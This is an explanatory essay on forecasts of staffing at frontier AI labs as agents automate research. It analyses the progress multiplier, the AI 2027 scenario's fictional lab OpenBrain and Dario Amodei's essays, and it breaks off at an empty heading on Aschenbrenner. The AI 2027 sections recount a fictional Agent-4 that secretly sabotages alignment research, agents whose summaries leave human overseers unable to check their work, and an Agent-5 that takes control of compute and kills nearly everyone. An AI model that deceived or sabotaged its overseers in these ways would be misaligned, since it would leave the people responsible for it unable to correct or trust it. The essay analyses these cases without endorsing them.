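# Forecasts of staffing at frontier AI labs as AI takes over research

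## What a staffing forecast for an AI lab has to say

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general AI models. They now hand a growing part of their own research to agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks, such as writing and running code. Several forecasters have tried to work out where this leads, mostly focusing on how fast AI will improve once AI does the research. A staffing forecast covers what happens to the people who did that research before, which these forecasters discuss more in passing.

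These answers are hard to compare because "AI does most of the research" can mean very different things. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude, the company's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that, for August, Anthropic put the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" at 26%, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude did not work entirely without human involvement in any area that Anthropic measured. None of these figures measures how many people the company employs.

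### How a lab divides its work

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop with lab staff and outside experts, divides a lab's research work between two jobs. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results, rank ideas and allocate compute (the computing power used to train models and run experiments and agents). Research engineers write the code for experiments, monitor runs to prevent crashes, fix bugs, find efficiency gains and build datasets. The jobs overlap a good deal in practice.

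Everyone in both jobs competes for the same chips. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) sketches a typical month in which one big training run uses most of the compute and the teams divide the rest. Each team does roughly one small training run a week, with miniature runs in between to test and debug code. Teams try the ideas that work at miniature scale in small runs, then in larger ones, and a few make it into the main run. While one team writes code, another team's experiment uses the hardware, so the chips are rarely idle for lack of code.

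The hours that a task takes are a poor guide to how much it matters. Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, talked to eight researchers about their projects. Forming hypotheses and planning were vital but seemed to take little of the time. Coding and debugging were just as important and took far longer, even for senior people who also planned and managed. An agent could therefore absorb most of the hours in a project and leave untouched the step on which the project depends. Eight interviews from 2024 are not much to go on, but the same split appears in newer work. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, judged that the pieces for automating the engineering were already in place, while he made AI's substitution for researchers with creative ideas conditional on scaling trends continuing. (Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, so he is hardly a neutral observer.)

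Forecasters call the skill on the scientist's side of the split "research taste", meaning skill at choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. Kokotajlo and Lifland think of it as how fast someone learns from experiments. They asked eight friends, current or former staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times faster, with a factor of 3.25 for taste alone. The sample is tiny and the forecasters already knew everyone in it, but if the gap is anything like that large, a staffing forecast can't treat researchers as interchangeable, and it matters a lot which of them stay.

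Employees already seem to divide work with agents this way. Anthropic interviewed its own engineers and found that they delegated tasks that were easy to check, low-stakes or boring, and kept most of the design work and the decisions that call for taste. This division was changing as the models improved.

A staffing forecast also has to cover the rest of the company. Toner and colleagues mention raising money, hiring, buying or renting hardware, and managing offices. A lab that sells its models also needs product teams, salespeople, lawyers and security staff. Automating research code doesn't directly change a lawyer's job, and it may create work for the security team. In the scenario AI 2027, for instance, better research agents make the fictional lab OpenBrain a more valuable target for theft.

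### Headcount, roles, dependence and authority

Even if AI does most of a lab's research, four questions remain open: how many people the lab employs (headcount), what they do (roles), how much research the lab would lose if they left (dependence), and who decides what it works on (authority). Separate names help because forecasters often answer one question but sound as though they have answered another.

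*When AI builds itself* claims that a firm of 100 people is increasingly able to match the output of one ten times its size, since every employee will have layers of agents working under them. If AI development becomes substantially automated, Anthropic expects that 100 people could match organizations of 10,000 or 100,000. These are ratios of output to people, and they don't indicate whether a lab will cut staff. A lab of 1,000 could reach the tenfold ratio by dismissing 900 people with the same output, or by keeping everyone and producing ten times as much.

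A lab's headcount can rise while its dependence on human researchers falls, and the reverse can also happen. In a hypothetical lab with 1,000 researchers and 1,000 other staff, agents take over nearly all the research. The company dismisses nobody and hires 2,000 more people to sell and guard the results, so its headcount doubles. Losing all the researchers would once have stopped the research, but now it would slow the work by perhaps a tenth. A second lab of the same original size keeps only the 100 researchers with the best taste and lets each of them direct a large team of agents. It has shrunk, but losing any one of those 100 would hurt more than losing any one of the original 1,000 would have. An outsider who saw only the payrolls would probably misjudge how much each lab depends on its researchers.

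Payrolls also change slowly. Toner and colleagues list hiring among the signs to watch. For example, a lab that laid off entry-level research engineers to hire research scientists would presumably expect to automate the engineering soon. But they warn that if AI takes over quickly, a lab could sideline its employees before its hiring and firing patterns change.

Authority is harder to observe, since a person can keep the right to approve work without being able to judge it. In AI 2027, people need several days to double-check what the lab's best AI does in one. A manager who approves that work still decides formally, but perhaps not in substance. Toner and colleagues propose a more informative measure, the ratio of compute used for experiments designed mainly by people to compute used for experiments designed mainly by AI. This would show how far a lab's leaders trust the agents' research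 taste, though a company might prefer not to disclose the ratio.

### The progress multiplier

The number that appears most often in these forecasts is the progress multiplier, which is easy to misread as a statement about staff. It is how many times faster a lab makes algorithmic progress with AI help than without it. Algorithmic progress is the gain from better methods, which get more capability out of the same compute. AI 2027 attributes about half of current AI progress to better methods and the rest to more compute. In its example, a multiplier of 1.5 means that one week with AI yields as much algorithmic progress as 1.5 weeks without it.

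The multiplier covers the whole research process, including the time experiments take to run, but not growth in compute. If compute growth supplies half of AI progress and continues at its old pace, a multiplier of 1.5 makes overall progress 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.25 times as fast. A multiplier of 10 makes it 5.5 times as fast.

The multiplier is also a relative speed, and a high value may not last. Suppose the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 halves every year under ordinary human research. At a multiplier of 100, it would halve every 3.65 days, but in the scenario's illustration it would halve only five to ten times before the improvements ran out. Those halvings would take a few weeks, which is not much longer than it takes to hire someone.

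A multiplier of 10 doesn't mean ten times the staff, mainly because extra workers have to share the same compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider a case where a digital copy replaces each researcher and does tasks 30 times as fast, so each hour of work comes with a thirtieth of the compute. In an informal poll, six AI safety researchers had guessed, at the median, that they would work at 60% of their usual speed with a tenth of their compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for frontier research, which depends more on compute, and extrapolated to about 22% for a thirtieth. The gain is therefore 30 × 0.22, or about 7. They estimate that then having 30 times as many workers adds only a further factor of 3.

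That comes to 900 times the labour for about 21 times the progress. The inputs are uncertain (the poll had only six respondents), and anyone who thinks experiments can be made much smaller without losing their value would get a higher figure for progress. But if compute is fixed and matters at all, and the extra workers are no better than the existing ones, ten times the progress takes much more than ten times the labour.

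Progress can grow more than labour if AIs choose better experiments, since experiments that are twice as valuable double progress with no extra labour. Kokotajlo and Lifland rely on this when they argue that slow steps elsewhere in the process need not cap the multiplier. But they guess that speeding up coding alone by about 100 times would make research only about 5 times faster, because people would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to run next.

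In an appendix, Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that both sides of the multiplier's comparison, with AI and without, assume the research staff that OpenBrain would have had if its past growth had continued, not the staff it actually has at the time. They set up their milestones the same way, so that slower hiring or layoffs wouldn't shift them. This is sensible if the aim is to measure the AI, but it means that a lab could dismiss half of its researchers without changing its multiplier.

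The multiplier also compares people with AI to people without AI, whereas measuring how much research depends on staff requires comparing AI with people to AI without people. With a multiplier of 10, research could stop if the people left, or they could be contributing nothing.

### Scenarios, models and surveys

Forecasts also differ in kind, and it would be unfair to hold them all to one standard.

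A scenario describes one concrete path in detail, with dates. Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors published AI 2027 in April 2025 and presented it as one of many possible futures. The year 2027 was their single most likely date for AI at that level, while their median dates were somewhat later. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalled giving one detail of the story perhaps a 10% or 20% chance and said that anything so specific will be unlikely. So one missed detail doesn't refute a scenario. Readers can judge whether each step follows from the one before, and can check the dated claims together as the dates pass. Scenarios are useful for forecasting staffing because writing one means placing people at the lab and giving them work, which produces answers about roles and authority even if nobody thought hard about them.

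A model uses equations to turn uncertain inputs into a range of outcomes. It should be judged on whether the inputs are plausible and how much the result moves when they change. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that a superhuman coder, an AI that does any coding task in AI research as well as the best human but faster and cheaply, would arrive in March 2027. Given that assumption, their median date for an AI equal to the best human researcher was July 2027, with an 80% interval from March 2027 to March 2028. If the superhuman coder arrives late, those dates no longer apply, but the estimated gap between the two AIs still does. Their multiplier for the later AI depended heavily on judgment. Three methods gave 417, 26 and 24, and they distrusted the 417 because it felt too high. They settled on 25 and later added a note that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment. Equations don't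 remove that judgment, but they make it easier to find. METR (2025), a research group that tests AI agents, noted that in some economic models automated AI research compresses many years of progress into months, and that people disagree considerably about what current measurements of such research imply.

The median answer to a survey can shift with the wording of the question. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, discussed in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the median date for artificial general intelligence was 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. The answers also changed a lot depending on whether the survey asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or the year that matched a given probability. Readers can judge a survey by its exact question and its choice of respondents, but it gives them no intermediate predictions to check. A date for general intelligence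 also implies nothing about how many people a lab will employ the year before.

The forecasts that matter most for staffing are scenarios, models and some looser essays. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's multiplier rises from 4, when AI takes over the coding, to 2,000 at superintelligence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which describes an AI workforce by its size and talent. The related idea of a fully automated firm extends AI labour to management. Takeoff models are equations for how fast AI improves once AI does AI research, and human labour is one of their inputs. People stay necessary in some forecasts, either because some tasks resist automation and hold back the rest or because, as in the "expanding pie" that Toner and colleagues describe, progress keeps requiring new kinds of human contribution as agents take over the old ones.

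## AI 2027 and the staff of OpenBrain

AI 2027, whose lead author Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, follows a series of agents, named Agent-0 to Agent-5, that help OpenBrain build their successors. OpenBrain's employees are a minor part of the story, and some of the most useful facts about them are in footnotes. Together, the passages about them describe a research staff that does most of the work in 2025 and can barely follow it by September 2027, although hardly anyone loses a job in that time.

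### Researchers become managers

AI 2027 puts OpenBrain's progress multiplier at 1.5 in early 2026. Agent-1 solves well-specified coding problems very quickly but is bad at even simple tasks that take a long time. The scenario compares it to a scatterbrained employee who does well under careful management. A day's work can usually be split into smaller tasks, so savvy employees give Agent-1 the routine ones.

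AI 2027 never gives a headcount for OpenBrain. The only clue to the company's size is a remark that its security is typical of a fast-growing tech company of about 3,000 people. A footnote adds that around 5% of the staff work on security, which would be 150 people at that size. The security staff are very capable, but the company mostly stops them from adopting policies that would slow research.

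In the AI 2027 scenario, Agent-2 is almost as good as the best human experts at research engineering by January 2027. Its research taste, or skill at choosing experiments, only matches the 25th percentile of OpenBrain's scientists. OpenBrain now makes algorithmic progress three times as fast as it would without AI, and every researcher in effect manages a team of AIs.

OpenBrain also limits knowledge of Agent-2's full abilities to a "silo" of 200 employees and 50 government officials. Of the 200 employees, 140 work on making the AI more capable and only 10 on alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend. If the company had 3,000 employees, more than nine in ten would be outside the silo, perhaps managing agents whose abilities they didn't fully know.

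That month, OpenBrain is paying human workers to record themselves solving long tasks, so that Agent-2 can learn from the recordings. AI 2027 estimates in a footnote that this takes roughly 20,000 full-time equivalents, who cost $4 billion a year at $100 an hour. That is nearly seven times a staff of 3,000. These workers are presumably contractors. If so, a count of OpenBrain's employees would miss most of the human labour it buys.

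In March 2027, OpenBrain develops Agent-3, the superhuman coder. It runs 200,000 copies, which AI 2027 estimates are equivalent to 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working 30 times as fast. These numbers are rough, since a footnote gives an average of eight copies of Agent-3 per coder, while the totals imply four. OpenBrain's engineers can no longer compete at writing code, but the company keeps them because managing the copies takes skills that Agent-3 lacks. Despite the added labour, the multiplier only rises to 4.

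The first departures come in May and result from tighter security rather than automation. Chinese spies stole Agent-2 in February, and the US government has since put military and intelligence personnel on OpenBrain's security team. The government's contract with OpenBrain now requires a security clearance for anyone who works on the company's models. Most employees get one in time. OpenBrain sidelines or fires some non-Americans, some people with suspect political views and some AI safety sympathizers, who it fears might leak information. Automation makes these losses easier to bear, and AI 2027 calls them only somewhat costly.

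### What the staff are worth in June 2027

By June most of the people at OpenBrain can no longer contribute usefully. Some don't realize this and do harm by micromanaging their AI teams, while others sit and watch the performance figures climb. The best researchers have stopped coding but still help with taste and planning. Their ideas are often useless, because the AIs reply with a report showing they tested the same idea three weeks earlier and found it unpromising. These researchers work longer and longer hours, in shifts around the clock, because they know these are the last few months in which their labour matters.

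An appendix on managing "a corporation of AIs" gives figures for the same month. OpenBrain spends 6% of its compute on running 250,000 copies of Agent-3 and 25% on experiments. The copies are organized somewhat like a company within OpenBrain, with subdivisions and managers, and they report results up the hierarchy. Human researchers give high-level feedback and do the few tasks where they still add a lot, but spend most of their time trying to keep up with what the AIs produce. The multiplier is 10. If OpenBrain removed all its human researchers, research would slow by 50%.

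The two descriptions seem at first to conflict. If most people contribute nothing, losing them should not halve the speed of research.

In June the lab makes progress 10 times as fast as its research staff would without AI. Without the researchers, it would be 5 times as fast, so they add five times what they could achieve unaided. In March the whole lab, including its agents, was only 4 times as fast, so the researchers contribute more in June than they did in March. Their share of the work has shrunk, but the lab's rate of progress has grown by a much larger factor.

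Suppose that OpenBrain has 1,000 researchers and that the 100 with the best taste provide all of this value of 5. Before AI, the average researcher contributed 0.001, a thousandth of the lab's progress. Now each of the 100 contributes 0.05, 50 times as much, and the other 900 contribute nothing.

The staff's 50% share of progress is a net figure, so if the micromanagers slow the lab down, the useful staff must contribute even more than 50%. Suppose total progress is 10 and the 900 reduce it by 1. The useful 100 must then add 6 for the staff's net contribution to be 5. Sending the 900 home would raise progress to 11, while sending the 100 home instead would cut it to 4. A lab in this position would have good reason to know exactly who belongs to which group, but the story doesn't suggest that OpenBrain's managers do.

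The clearance rules behind May's dismissals should affect the valuable researchers about as often as the others, because nationality and political views have nothing to do with research taste. If the rules removed a tenth of the researchers at random, and June's numbers already applied in May, the lab would lose 5% of its speed on average, which fits the phrase "somewhat costly" quite well. The actual loss could be far from that average, depending on whether any of the 100 valuable researchers were dismissed.

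AI 2027 doesn't derive the 50%, which is probably a guess. It also doesn't indicate whether research would stay slow without people or whether the AIs would soon learn to do without them. It gives the figure only for June and nothing similar for later months. At September's multiplier of 50, the researchers would only need to account for 10% of progress to be worth as much as in June, and the text suggests that even 10% would be too high by then.

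### A board of directors for 300,000 agents

In July, OpenBrain releases a smaller version of Agent-3 that costs a tenth as much to run and is still better than the typical OpenBrain employee. Agent-4 follows in September. A single copy running at human speed is better at AI research than any person, and OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human speed. AI 2027 describes these copies as a corporation within a corporation, where a year passes every week.

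The table estimates how many agents each employee would have to look after. It assumes that the staff stays at 3,000, because the scenario gives no later headcount. The last column converts the agents into the equivalent number of people working at normal speed. The March figure is based on the 50,000 coders, and the September figure counts each copy of Agent-4 as one researcher.

| 2027 | Copies | Speed (human = 1) | Multiplier | Copies per employee | Human-speed workers per employee |
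|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 200,000 | 30 | 4 | 67 | 500 |
| June | 250,000 | not stated | 10 | 83 | – |
| September | 300,000 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 5,000 |

The copies' speed is a larger problem than their number. The number of copies per employee rises by only half between March and September, to 100, and managing 100 subordinates doesn't sound impossible. But during an eight-hour shift in September, those copies do 40,000 hours of work, which would take one person 20 years at 2,000 hours a year. The employee would have to check all of it during the same shift, even though the copies are better researchers than any human.

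Hiring wouldn't solve this. Even with 9,000 employees, each would face nearly seven working years of AI output per shift. Reducing that to one year would take 60,000 employees. Restricting the work to the silo would make the problem far worse, since its 200 members would have 1,500 AI copies each.

People at OpenBrain can only look at summaries, which the AIs write. AI 2027 compares the AIs' relationship with OpenBrain's people to OpenBrain's relationship with its board of directors. A board can approve or reject a strategy, but it relies on reports from the managers it oversees and rarely knows enough to notice what those reports leave out. People in the silo have started to say "Agent-4 thinks that" about the whole collective, roughly as an outsider might talk about a company.

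AI 2027 also has Agent-4 running much of OpenBrain's day-to-day operation, including its cybersecurity. Copies of Agent-4 watch the network for suspicious traffic and test it for weaknesses, which was probably a good part of the security team's job. The agents take over this work because they are the best hackers available, even though the risk of theft might have seemed a reason to keep expanding the security team.

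### Why taste outlasts coding

In AI 2027, OpenBrain's staff lose their usefulness for coding before they lose it for research taste. Code is easier to train on because it gives quick feedback (a program works or it doesn't) and the company has a large codebase to learn from. There is less data on research taste, and it takes much longer to find out whether a choice was good. AIs do have some advantages in taste, such as knowing the literature and producing many ideas with little effort, but AI 2027 judges that their weaknesses outweigh these in early 2027.

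In March, limited compute for experiments keeps the multiplier at 4. OpenBrain gains the labour of 50,000 coders working at 30 times human speed, equivalent to 1.5 million at normal speed, but the multiplier rises only from 3 to 4. By September the agents amount to 15 million researchers at normal speed, ten times as many, and the multiplier is 12.5 times as high, at 50. Because extra labour raised the multiplier so little in March, most of the later gain must come from better choices about which experiments to run. In a footnote that supports this reading, AI 2027 estimates that a multiplier above about 25 requires AIs with substantially better research taste than the best human researchers.

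OpenBrain reaches 25 in August, the same month as the second of the authors' four milestones:

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Any coding task in AI research as well as the best human, but faster and cheaply | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The same for every cognitive task in AI research | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research vastly better than the best human | November 2027 |
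| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task much better than the best human | December 2027 |

AI 2027 bases its dates on estimates of how long people alone would need for each step, shortened to account for help from AI. The most important period for the staff is the five months between the superhuman coder and the superhuman AI researcher, when human research taste is still valuable but human coding no longer is. This period includes both the engineers who manage agents in March and the exhausted researchers of June. From August on, by definition, even the best human can't outperform the AI at any cognitive research task, so if OpenBrain still needs people, it must be for something other than research skill.

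Whether those five months are plausible depends on how fast an AI can acquire research taste, which was the employees' last advantage. In the story, Agent-3 can acquire it quickly because automated coding lets OpenBrain mass-produce training exercises for the model's weak skills. One exercise gives a thousand copies of Agent-3 a few hundred chips, an internet connection and some research problems, and scores them on how impressive their results are.

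Research taste is slow to learn because experiments take time and compute, and faster coding doesn't remove either limit. The bottleneck that holds the multiplier at 4 should therefore slow the training of taste as well. But OpenBrain's agents run huge numbers of small experiments every day, so they see far more hunches succeed or fail than any person does in a career. If lessons from small experiments carry over to large ones, five months might be enough for the agents to learn taste. If they mostly don't, OpenBrain could stay in something like its March 2027 state for years, with well-paid engineers in charge of agents that are superb at coding but bad at choosing which experiments to run.

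### Who stays in the two endings

In September the company's monitoring tools pick up signs that Agent-4 is secretly sabotaging some of the alignment research. The human alignment researchers write a memo, and in October somebody leaks it to the press. The government responds by setting up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials. The White House also considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive, but backs off after intense protests from employees. Most of these employees have contributed nothing to the research since June at the latest, but their protests work because they can still embarrass the company and the government.

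The committee then votes on whether to keep using Agent-4, and the story splits in two.

In the "race" ending of AI 2027, the Oversight Committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain has about ten alignment researchers in the silo, supported by many copies of Agent-3. They can code experiments easily but are short of human judgment, since nobody can trust Agent-3 to tell a good solution from one that merely looks good. The company ignores their warnings, as it has ignored earlier memos. By mid-2028 Agent-5 controls nearly all of OpenBrain's compute. It still needs permission for high-level decisions, but the people in charge almost always grant it. Leaders and managers keep doing their jobs in 2029, though for most of them the work has become a charade. In mid-2030 the AI kills nearly everyone.

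In the "slowdown" ending, the vote is 6–4 for slowing down, and OpenBrain hires several dozen outside alignment researchers, which gives it five times as much alignment expertise. They question isolated copies of Agent-4, catch them contradicting each other and gather enough evidence to shut the system down. Hundreds more alignment researchers have joined by January 2028. AIs still do all of the coding and most of the thinking, and AI 2027 estimates that hundreds of top researchers would need many years to do the same work without them. The company doesn't fully trust its AIs, so it needs people to read the experiment reports, argue about them and decide whether the next system is safe to build.

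Keeping staff in a position to check the AI slows research. In AI 2027, OpenBrain replaces Agent-4 with Safer-1, which reasons in plain English so that the researchers can follow it. Agent-4 had made research 70 times as fast as the staff could manage unaided, whereas Safer-1 starts at 20 times. A forecast based only on research output would not predict this switch, since it makes sense only if someone is afraid of what the faster AI will do.

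The need for human checkers doesn't last either. In April 2028 Safer-4 is superintelligent, and the alignment researchers can't keep up. Its safety case (the written argument that it is safe to use) seems sound, but AIs wrote most of it. The technical staff watch their screens while the AIs tutor them at what AI 2027 calls a "maddeningly slow rate".

In AI 2027, people keep formal authority throughout. The enlarged Oversight Committee has between ten and twenty members, half from the tech companies and half from the government, including the President. Every member must approve any change to the document that sets the AIs' goals and rules. The chief executive consults Safer-3 on most of his decisions, and it keeps research reports ready on the hundred questions it predicts are most likely to come up. He is free to ignore its advice, but he would probably seldom have reason to.

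OpenBrain's total headcount very probably rises in this ending, although AI 2027 never discusses it. In November 2027 the President effectively shuts down the AI projects of the five closest American competitors, and much of their staff moves to OpenBrain. A few months later the company starts buying car factories and converting them to build robots. AIs watch the factory workers through cameras and tell them exactly how to install each part. If these workers become OpenBrain employees, the company could end up with many more staff than it had before its research was automated, nearly all of them in jobs unrelated to AI research.

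### Lost usefulness without layoffs

In AI 2027, human research skills quickly lose their value, but OpenBrain's payroll stays about the same, so the scenario is not a forecast of mass layoffs at AI labs. AI 2027 doesn't explain why OpenBrain keeps so many idle researchers, but its numbers suggest an answer.

OpenBrain would save little by laying off staff. The metrics on the web version of AI 2027 put its compute costs at $40 billion for 2026. If 3,000 employees cost a million dollars each (an invented but not unreasonable figure), the whole staff costs $3 billion, and laying off half of them would save less than 4% of the compute bill. It would also leave 1,500 resentful former employees with secrets that, according to AI 2027, are often simple enough to pass on in conversation. The government has already had trouble with spies and would not welcome that risk.

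AI 2027 focuses on researchers, executives and officials, and hardly mentions OpenBrain's sales staff, lawyers and product teams, even though the company takes in $35 billion in 2026. Their jobs would presumably be at risk too, since Agent-3-mini outperforms the typical employee in July 2027.

AI 2027 says that the events of 2027, which take the AIs from doing most of a research engineer's job to beating all humans at everything, could plausibly go about five times slower or faster. The starting date was also uncertain. Notes added later explain that Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030 when the scenario came out, and that a July 2025 update made the forecast's median another year and a half later. The authors also expect the subsequent steps to take longer if the superhuman coder comes later.

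In AI 2027, OpenBrain's best researchers still matter in June, but by September nobody can keep up with the AI. A large company can barely plan a reorganization in three months. At a fifth of the speed, the same change would take 15 months, and OpenBrain would have to decide what to do with hundreds of researchers who had nothing left to contribute.

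## The "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and the fully automated firm

Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei has suggested that companies might keep paying people in the position of the idle researchers at the fictional lab OpenBrain. But his best-known image of an AI workforce, the "country of geniuses in a datacenter", doesn't describe the company that owns the datacenter.

### A workforce without an employer

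In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay about the benefits of AI, Amodei used the phrase to summarize what he meant by "powerful AI". Such a model is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics and programming. It can do anything a remote worker can do on a computer, including ordering materials and giving people instructions. It works alone for hours, days or weeks and asks for clarification when necessary, as a smart employee would. It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment.

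The computers used to train the model can then run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei based this speed on 2024 systems, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. The copies can do unrelated tasks or work together, and some groups might be trained for particular kinds of work.

A lab that is still training new models can't use the same chips to run copies, so its own research workforce would be smaller than Amodei's "millions". AI 2027 uses the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" for June 2027, when OpenBrain runs 250,000 copies on 6% of its compute. At that rate, all of its compute would run about 4 million copies, which is consistent with Amodei's figure.

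Amodei's later numbers are illustrations more than estimates. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he repeated the definition and asked readers to imagine 50 million geniuses appearing in about 2027, each taking ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. They would do the work of 500 million people, over 30 times the research labour that OpenBrain has in September 2027. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), the country had 100 million inhabitants. Amodei assigned 10 million each to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research, intelligence and general science, and left the rest open. He didn't mention a group that builds better AI. These numbers are not forecasts for a lab, because he was comparing the power of nations.

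Readers have different ideas of who would employ Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Hagens (2026), in *A Country of Geniuses*, took the phrase to mean something like a vast workforce, slightly larger than the population of Spain. Programmable Mutter's *The engineer as magus* called the idea "genius-as-a-service". The difference matters for a lab because a service goes to whoever pays rather than to one employer, and every copy that works for a customer uses chips that could have run one for the lab's own research. We can't learn from either reading how many people the lab employs or who reports to whom, and Amodei doesn't say.

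### What the geniuses can't speed up

Amodei doesn't expect the country to transform the world overnight. He thinks extra intelligence can be useless when something else is scarce, just as more pilots don't help an air force that is short of planes. He lists five such limits: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, human constraints such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics. He expects intelligence to find ways around many of these over time, but not around physics.

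He does describe who does what in his main example, biology. The AI is a "virtual biologist" that runs the whole research process, controlling lab robots or telling people which experiments to do, as a professor would tell graduate students. People still have work because somebody has to handle the cells. An AI lab has much less manual work, since its experiments are programs that an agent can start itself. If the biology example carries over, AI would take over the researchers' thinking and leave them little manual work.

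In a footnote, Amodei added that AI would probably help build better AI, but with a smaller effect than people might imagine, because other limits would eventually take over. In the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, one reader saw no argument for why progress should stop at the level of top humans, and another replied by pointing to the footnote. The first reader's objection seems fair, because the footnote is mostly about science outside AI and doesn't identify what an AI lab would run short of.

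Amodei has since given this feedback loop much more weight. In January 2026 he thought AI might be only one or two years from building its successor autonomously. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation. He wanted companies to slow down, partly for this reason.

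### Pay without work, and work without pay from the lab

*The Adolescence of Technology* contains Amodei's most direct statement about a lab's own staff. He recommended that companies first look for creative ways to reassign employees and so possibly avoid layoffs. In the long term, he wrote, if companies become far more valuable, it may be feasible to pay people "even long after they are no longer providing economic value in the traditional sense". He added that Anthropic was considering a range of options for its own employees and would share them soon.

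This would produce a payroll much like OpenBrain's in late 2027, except that the company would have chosen it. A lab could probably afford it, since salaries cost little compared with compute. Amodei only raised the possibility, and he didn't estimate how many employees would end up in this position or when.

Amodei's proposals from later in 2026 would give people work at the labs, although not necessarily as employees. In September he called on every frontier lab to let a team of outside evaluators work inside the company, with access like an employee's. They would check safety practices, report incidents and help assess how the lab trains its models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the other labs.

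In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei argued that AI's risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes Anthropic's decision that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research on making future models more capable. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account, reports that Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. It also quotes a post in which he says a speed limit would "make sure humans stay in the loop".

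Häggström, a mathematician who wants labs to stop altogether, found 14 days so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. In the AI 2027 scenario, six months separate Agent-3 from Agent-4, so a 14-day wait would take up about 8% of the gap and a 90-day wait about half. Either would give researchers time to study the new model, but they might still fail to understand it. The 14-day rule also lets the lab's older models continue the research.

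Unlike a role that depends on skill, a human role required by a rule can last after people have stopped being useful to the research, but only as long as the company or the government keeps the rule.

### The last 10% of a job

Amodei has made two claims about human work that seem hard to reconcile. Lichtenberg (2026) reported both in the Fortune article *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath*. In May 2026 Amodei said that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone does the other 10%, which expands to fill their time and makes them about ten times as productive. In June he warned that significant, lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". Lichtenberg describes the May position as more moderate and the June warning as a return to alarm.

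But both claims were already in *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei wrote that the remaining 10% would expand to employ almost everyone, but that in the long run AI would become so capable and cheap that this would no longer hold. He described the same sequence in January 2026, using farming as his example. Better tools first made farmers more productive. Machines then took over whole tasks, but each farmer could do far more of what was left, so farmers' wages, and perhaps even their numbers, kept rising. Eventually machines did nearly everything, and employment in farming collapsed. The May and June statements seem to describe different stages of this process.

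If people do 10% of the work, each person can produce ten times as much as before, so a company needs ten times the output to keep everyone busy. If their share drops to 5%, it needs 20 times the output, and at 1% it needs 100 times. Jobs start to disappear once the human share falls faster than output grows, which could happen well before AI can do everything. A lab may reach that point early because, although it would always like more research, limited compute makes it hard to run ten times as many experiments.

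Former farmers found work in factories, but Amodei would bet "pretty strongly" against a similar recovery this time. He argues that AI is improving faster than earlier technologies did, and that it covers such a broad range of mental work that it will also be good at many of the new jobs. It also tends to match less able workers first, so the people it displaces first may be those who find it hardest to move to more demanding work. And AI companies train each new model on what the last one did badly, often fixing the weakness within months.

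This last reason matters most inside a lab, because a lab chooses which gaps in its models' abilities to close and knows AI research better than any other kind of work. If 10% of the work is left to its researchers, the lab can train the next model on those tasks.

Comparative advantage might leave people some work even if AI did everything better, because the number of AI copies would be limited and they would be most useful where their lead over people was largest. In 2024 Amodei thought this could keep the human economy going for a little while after the country of geniuses arrived. By January 2026 he doubted that it would help much, because if AI is thousands of times more productive than people, even a tiny cost of dealing with them could make them not worth employing. In a lab, dealing with people includes waiting for their answers. An agent that works at 50 times human speed and has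 to wait an hour for a colleague's answer could have done 50 hours of human work in that time.

The two claims are compatible in principle, but the more optimistic one is hard to reconcile with how fast Amodei expects AI to advance. Lichtenberg points out that markets and workers need time to adjust before a larger output can create jobs. The 10% stage would have to last long enough for companies to find uses for the extra work and hire people to do it. Programming, which is only part of a researcher's job, may already have reached that stage at Anthropic. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in January that AI did 90% of the programming for the company's products, including its own AI.

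Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, has found little sign of the later stage in the American economy. According to Lichtenberg, McCrory wrote in July 2026 that unemployment had not risen more among workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate. Hiring of young workers in the most exposed jobs had softened, but there was no occupation on the Labor Department's list in which Claude handled every task. These findings fit the 10% stage but don't show how long it will last. National figures also include many employers that use AI much less than a frontier lab does.

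### Aschenbrenner's automated researchers

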